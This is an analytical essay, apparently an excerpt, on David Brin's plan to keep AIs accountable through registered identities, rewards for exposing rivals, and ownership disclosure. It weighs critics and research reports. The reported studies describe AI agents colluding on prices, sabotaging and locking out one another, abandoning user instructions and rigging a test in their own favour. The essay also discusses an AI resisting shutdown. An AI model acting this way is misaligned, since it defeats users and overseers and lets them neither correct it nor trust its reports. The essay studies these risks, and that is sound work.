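A name that exists only as a code is easy to fake. Brin considered recording identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, but he worried that AIs might find flaws in mathematics that humans think is secure. He therefore wants every AI above a certain level of ability to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware, though most of its work could happen elsewhere. Anyone in doubt could query the kernel to confirm which AI they were dealing with, much as they might check a person's driving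 licence.

Customers would do much of the enforcing. People already demand identification from strangers who want their trust, and Brin suggests demanding it from AIs "if they want our business". A company hiring an AI to manage its accounts, for example, could ask each candidate for a name, check the name against the kernel and look up the AI's record. If the AI it hires later steals money, the theft goes on that record, and other customers can refuse to deal with the AI.

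But the customer might never notice the theft, so Brin also wants to reward AIs that expose one another's misconduct. An AI that caught the thief could earn memory, processing power or electricity. He thinks AIs could monitor one another long after human inspectors could no longer keep up, and that lawmakers would not need to define every offence in advance. The rewards would also give AIs a reason to report any that refused to identify themselves.

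In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) adds a rule to stop a successful AI from growing too powerful. AIs that grew larger and behaved well could reproduce by dividing into smaller ones of a suitable size, to keep the competition fair. He calls this part tricky and expects some AIs to cheat.

Brin relies on rivalry because he does not believe programmers can build ethics into a machine. In *Ah, the Unabomber*, he says that writing a novel to tie together Isaac Asimov's robot stories, with their laws of robotics, convinced him that such efforts "will never work". He hopes ethics will emerge from competition instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone knows how to give a superintelligence good values, but they reject this solution. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they predict that AIs clever enough to matter would probably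 collude.

The scheme has a gap even if the AIs do not collude. A kernel can show which AI acted, but not who gave it the order. An AI working for a bank could be registered and have a spotless record with its customers while it helped the bank's owners hide money. A rival might expose this, but only if someone other than the owners paid the reward and decided what counted as misconduct.

Brin recognised part of the difficulty in July 2023, when he wrote that top AIs cannot be rivals if a corporation or a politburo controls them. His remedy for owner capture therefore requires owners to give up some of their control over the AIs, which they have little reason to do voluntarily. A government could compel them, but it would need considerable power over the companies. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears would also think it dangerous to restrain owners by loosening human control over powerful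 AIs.

### Measures against human owners

The 2018 reply to Feng also proposes measures aimed at the human owners, including a two-sentence international treaty. Anyone who claims to own something, whether a house, a company or an algorithm, would have to say so publicly. There could be no more than two layers of shell companies before the chain of ownership reached living people or a fully transparent foundation. Brin expected criminals to abandon so much undeclared property that honest taxpayers everywhere might get a tax holiday.

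Brin links his treaty to AI through the work of two law professors. In 2014 Shawn Bayern showed that a person could give an algorithm something like legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Lynn LoPucki later argued that such algorithms would probably prosper first in crime and other activities that benefit from secrecy. Under the treaty, the human or foundation behind such a company would have to come forward, so nobody could pretend that the software had no owner.

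A commenter called donzelion, who said he was a lawyer, replied that the very rich seldom hide what they own, because they disclose their assets to banks to borrow against them. He thought they were usually hiding their intentions. When Rockefeller secretly bought land around Jackson Hole in Wyoming, he needed to conceal his plan to turn it into a national park.

This is a good objection for the leading AI companies. People already know that Google owns its AI, but it is harder to find out what Google does with it. Disclosure would be more useful against secretive trading firms or front companies that buy computing power. To work as Brin intends, the treaty would also need worldwide enforcement, and giving anyone that much authority is in tension with his criticism of central power.

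Brin also wants citizens to own shares in the means of production. He prefers this to a guaranteed welfare income, and recommends two works of fiction, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, as warnings against such an income. As a precedent, he claims that the American founders redistributed a quarter of the land in the former British colonies. He expects people to denounce his plan as socialism, but considers it the opposite of both Feng's party hierarchy and an oligarchy of owners, because it would spread wealth and influence as widely as possible.

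Shares would protect people better from poverty than from oligarchs. Someone with one vote among 300 million shareholders has almost no say in how a company uses its AI, though the dividends might pay for a lawyer or a political campaign. By Carvalho's reasoning, citizens would also have to win the shares while owners still needed workers.

### Who writes the rules

Every part of this programme needs an authority, because somebody must register the AIs, hand out the rewards, break up any AI that grows too large and punish owners who lie about their property. Brin insists that competition needs rules, and that therefore applies to his own scheme. In July 2023 he agreed with a reader who wrote that rivalry among AIs would need "rules and referees".

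In January 2026, Brin repeated that somebody must make the rules and added that this is what politics is for. He also hoped that AIs might choose to create "just barely enough overmind". An overmind is a higher intelligence that supervises many lesser ones, and the one in his novel *Earth* governs the planet with very little interference.

The overmind is an odd ideal for someone who distrusts pyramids of power, since it would sit on top of one. Brin acknowledges that China's Communist Party sees itself similarly, as a small group overseeing more competitive systems below it, but says the party's version is too hierarchical. He does not say how much hierarchy would be acceptable. His other writing suggests testing whether the people under the rules can criticise, sue and replace whoever makes them. Elected governments can pass that test, but the party fails it, and a superhuman overmind might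 too, however lightly it governed. Brin therefore rejects a monopoly of power, but he needs a government strong enough to prevent one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals would give officials more direct power over AI than Brin's identity checks and rewards would, but competing companies would still own the models. They are therefore much closer to Brin's regulated rivalry than to Feng's state ownership.

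## Would competing AIs hold their owners to account?

Competition between owners does not necessarily protect anyone else. Medieval lords competed too, and most of their peasants stayed poor and unfree.

### Lords competed too

Lords fought mainly over land, and the peasants came with it. An English villein, a peasant bound to a manor, could not sue his lord over his holding in the king's courts, and the manor court belonged to the lord. A neighbouring lord who heard of an injustice there had nobody to report it to and would have gained nothing by reporting it.

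Competition among lords did sometimes help peasants. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in 1348 and 1349, workers were scarce and lords lured them away from one another with higher pay. In 1351 Parliament, which landowners dominated, tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. Wages rose anyway, and serfdom had nearly disappeared from England by 1500. Landlords in much of eastern Europe were also short of labour, but over the next few centuries they bound their peasants more tightly. Historians still argue about why the two regions diverged, but rivalry among lords was not enough by itself to help peasants.

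Comparing the manor with a modern courtroom suggests that people who own no AI also need public rules that make cheating customers an offence, evidence open enough for a rival to find, and a court that the accused doesn't control. The public must then be able to act on the verdict by suing, voting or taking its business elsewhere.

Rivals may keep quiet even under these conditions. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. Car makers routinely buy and test one another's cars, but the crucial evidence came from a small non-profit group and researchers at West Virginia University, who measured emissions on ordinary roads. The case supports Brin's faith in watchdog groups more than his faith in competitors.

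Brin's best reply on ownership appears in the comments under his July 2023 post. He argues that humans will control the mines, factories and electricity grids for a very long time, so AIs will compete for human favour by reporting one another's schemes, and those that please people most will get the most resources. However, most people don't control a factory or a grid. An AI that wanted electricity would have reason to please the power station's owner, which could easily be the company that owned the AI. Brin's reply works only if the public controls some of these resources, for example through an agency that hands out the rewards.

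### Who keeps an AI's reward

The rewards Brin proposes for AIs resemble those people already get for exposing misconduct. He also supports cash prizes for whistleblowers in science, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. A prize like this can turn an employee against an employer because the employee keeps the money.

Under present law, an AI cannot own anything. If a bank owned or rented an AI that won extra processors for exposing a fraud, the processors would belong to the bank. The bank might gladly let its AI investigate other banks, but it would have no reason to let the AI report the bank itself.

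Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal change that would alter this, although their purpose is to prevent a war between people and AIs at least as capable as people. In their example, a company's goals overlap by 40 percent with those of its AI. A replacement with an 80 percent overlap would be worth much more, so the company wants to switch the AI off or reprogram it. The AI expects this and has reason to resist. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by striking first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

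A simple promise of peace would not solve the problem, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. A right not to be switched off would not solve it either, because the AI could not trust people to keep honouring that right as AIs became more capable. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little if it already expects to be switched off.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give such AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to hold property and to sue for harm. People might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each side would value what it received more than what it gave up. As the gains from trade accumulated, both would have more to lose from a war than they could win.

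Under Brin's scheme, an AI with these rights could own its reward and sue a company that took it. It could then gain by reporting its own operator, and a court could fine it for lying. Salib and Goldstein call the rights "not a panacea". Their model also has only two sides, humans and AIs, so it cannot show which humans would gain. They expect people to keep finding work even if AIs become better at everything, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks. This does not imply that the work would pay well.

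Letting AIs own property would also create dangers. An AI that doesn't age could save its rewards indefinitely, buy companies, hire lobbyists and become the kind of owner Brin fears. His rule that successful AIs should divide into smaller ones would help only if somebody enforced it. A company could also make its AI sign a contract handing over any reward or promising silence, unless the law voided such contracts.

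It may also be hard to tell which AI has earned the money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. If one copy exposes a fraud and another commits one, a court has to decide whether they are the same AI. Brin's registered identities are meant to address this problem, but in January 2026 he acknowledged that AIs might find it hard to keep their separate parts sincerely competing.

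People might also take the property back. In a discussion of *Beyond Control*, a forum post on AI rights, one reader asked why humans would not pass a law to confiscate an AI's fortune. Another replied that after enough rounds of trade in Salib and Goldstein's model (1,661, as they recalled), humans would lose more from confiscation than they gained. But a small group that controlled the legislature might keep the confiscated wealth and leave everyone else with the losses.

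Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, writes in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* that AI agents must not have independent legal personhood, because he fears that people will mistake a convincing simulation for a sentient being. Salib and Goldstein could answer that corporations are legal persons without being sentient. But their proposal would still make it harder to switch off an AI that turns out to be dangerous, since the AI would have money and lawyers.

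### When silence pays better

An AI might not expose a rival's wrongdoing even if it could keep the reward for doing so. Suppose one lender's AI discovers that another lender is overcharging its customers. Exposing the overcharging has a 50 percent chance of convincing the authorities, and pays $3 million if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Staying silent pays $2 million, because the first lender can keep its own charges high while nobody is looking at the market. Exposure is worth only $1.5 million on average, so the AI stays silent.

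The result would reverse if open loan records raised the chance of being believed above two-thirds. At 80 percent, for example, exposure would be worth $2.4 million. A regulator could also reverse the result by raising the reward above $4 million or penalising silence. If the first lender faced a 25 percent chance of a $4 million fine for concealing what it knew, it would make only $1 million on average by keeping quiet.

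Competition authorities already use a similar method on people. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

More lenders would help too, as long as they behaved differently from one another. Suppose nine other lenders also know, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of talking. The chance that all nine keep quiet is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39 percent. If the first AI profits from silence only when none of the others talk, the average value of silence falls to about $775,000, and the first AI should speak up.

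The result changes again if all the lenders rent the same model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on one model gave their branch of a software project the same name. If the other nine lenders' AIs always made the same choice, the chance that they all stayed silent would be 90 percent. Keeping quiet would then be worth $1.8 million, more than speaking up. Brin is therefore right to insist that the AIs differ substantially from one another, which having many companies does not guarantee.

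The problem is worse if both lenders have the same owner. Suppose refunds and fines would cost the overcharging lender $6 million. The owner would collect $3 million from a successful report but lose $6 million, so it would tell its AIs not to report the overcharging. Raising the reward to $8 million wouldn't help, because the owner could then profit by staging offences and reporting them.

In July 2023 comments, Brin conceded that a very clever AI might fake a plot by a rival and win human gratitude for stopping it. He could not promise that the trick would fail, but asked why an AI that gained power by taking care of people would ever stop doing so. One answer is that it might no longer need their favour.

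Pricing experiments suggest that collusion needs very little planning. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers put two copies of a simple learning algorithm in a simulated market. Each learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a much larger one, and the threat of a price war kept both prices high. The algorithms had no explicit agreement, which is what regulators usually look for.

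*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish and Gonczarowski, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached prices above the competitive level on their own in markets with few sellers, partly to avoid price wars. Small changes to seemingly harmless instructions affected how high the prices went. An owner could therefore profit from collusion without asking for it, and would be hard to convict.

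In Anthropic's version, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it. Each was supposed to maximise its own profit, so undercutting should have pushed prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by using the public price list.

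In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although their only instruction was to maximise profit. Rogelberg (2025) reports similar price-fixing among trading bots in a study by the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

These markets show what Brin's scheme would have to overcome, but they don't test it, because they lacked the rewards he proposes for exposing misconduct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real-world attack in 2026 by a group of OpenAI agents that shared their methods on a message board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any of the agents tried to report the others or stop them.

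An AI that did speak up might not persuade other AIs. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was split among individual members. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

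### Three agents on one project

Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions conflict. It gave three copies of the same model access to one piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

Every model tested ended up in what Anthropic calls a "turf war". The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

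Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Greater ability was not always an advantage, because the most capable models often locked the others out before negotiating.

Four days later, Brin wrote that none of this surprised him. Anthropic had observed that agents lack the norms, reputations and means of redress that people rely on, and Brin added "incentives" and "accountability" to the list. He thinks agents without these will evolve as predators that either attack one another or join forces against shared prey.

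A critic of rivalry could draw the opposite lesson and argue that developers should improve the models and avoid setting them against each other. Each agent was following its user's instructions, much like a warrior from one of Brin's castles, and the software was worse as a result. The peaceful outcomes came from a different model, with no rewards or referee. But Anthropic doubts that better individual models will be enough.

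The experiment does not show which view is right, or whether referees and rewards would have prevented the sabotage, because it had no rules of the kind Brin wants. It is good evidence against leaving competing agents to regulate themselves, which Brin also opposes.

Some of the Mythos 5 agents devised a contest in which the fastest version of the software would win, and the losers gave up their own tasks. This looks like Brin's regulated competition on a small scale, but the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral and still favour it. Agents that can agree to abandon their users' instructions might also agree to hide things from their users.

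### Who gains from being able to see

Rules and rewards depend on evidence, and Brin would counter secrecy by letting everyone watch everyone. Bruce Schneier objects that equal visibility helps the stronger party more. A police officer who demands someone's identification can search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's badge in return gives the citizen no comparable power.

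Schneier compares power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and an organisation each see their information rise from 2 to 3. If the person's exponent is 1, the value of that information also rises from 2 to 3. If the organisation's exponent is 3, the value rises from 8 to 27, so the gap between them grows from 6 to 24. He concludes that forcing governments to be open generally protects liberty, while forcing ordinary people to be open generally harms it.

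In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin says this imbalance is exactly the problem the Enlightenment set out to solve. He argues that powerful people can exploit secrets even more than they can shared information. His remedy is to set elites against each other, such as unions against managers and regulators against moguls, and to let citizens pool their influence in non-governmental organisations. In Schneier's terms, joining such a group raises the members' exponent. Brin admits that elites "keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion", but thinks the freedom people already have proves the effort isn't hopeless.

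Brin also asks who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite, and suspects that elites would write the definition. He has a point, but the law often draws such lines by office or size without much trouble. Many countries require ministers to declare their interests and listed companies to publish their accounts, but don't require either of ordinary people.

Brin and Schneier both approve of citizens recording the police. Schneier tells the story of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, who had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then cut their offer to Crespo from 15 years in prison to seven and charged the detective with perjury. Brin takes the story as support for his view. However, the recording mattered because Crespo also had a defence lawyer and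 a court that would hear it.

AI increases the advantage that Schneier says powerful parties have in using information. A bank and its customer might have equal access to each other's records, but the bank could have its AI study millions of customers while the customer struggled to read one contract. A consumer group with a good AI model of its own could narrow the gap if it could pay for the computing power.

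Openness can also help companies collude, as Anthropic's agents did when they matched prices on the public list. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing what individual buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because each supplier could now see when another gave a discount. There is therefore a better case for publishing records of misconduct and ownership than for publishing every price a company charges.

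### Why a powerful AI would take part

All of this assumes that powerful AIs would want to join a system of mutual checks. In January 2026 Brin addressed an argument to any AIs that might read his blog. He reasoned that the universe looks empty, perhaps because most civilisations settle into rigid hierarchies and stagnate, so a wise AI would choose the rarer system that created it. This argument rests on a guess about aliens and would give a selfish AI little reason to change its plans.

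The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, published a post that gives a more practical reason. Its author agrees with Brin about reciprocal accountability and credits the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* with an earlier version of the idea. The author also responds to Michael Anissimov, who objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, since humans acquired the wish to belong over millions of years of living in groups. The author accepts this but says that gratitude isn't necessary, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation are so great that joining would be an AI's only rational choice.

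That explains more than Brin's appeal does, and it fits Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade. But the reasoning holds only while an AI needs what others can provide. An AI that could build its own chips and power stations might do better alone, much as Carvalho's factory family no longer needs workers. An AI could also belong to a civilisation without treating everyone in it well, as medieval lords did.

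The post also suggests that a superintelligent AI would probably resemble an organisation of many human-level AIs, each perhaps made of simpler ones. If so, designers could build a single system whose parts check each other's work, which might catch errors that a uniform system would miss. But a company that owned the system would also own the parts that do the checking, and could design them to ignore some of the company's own misdeeds.
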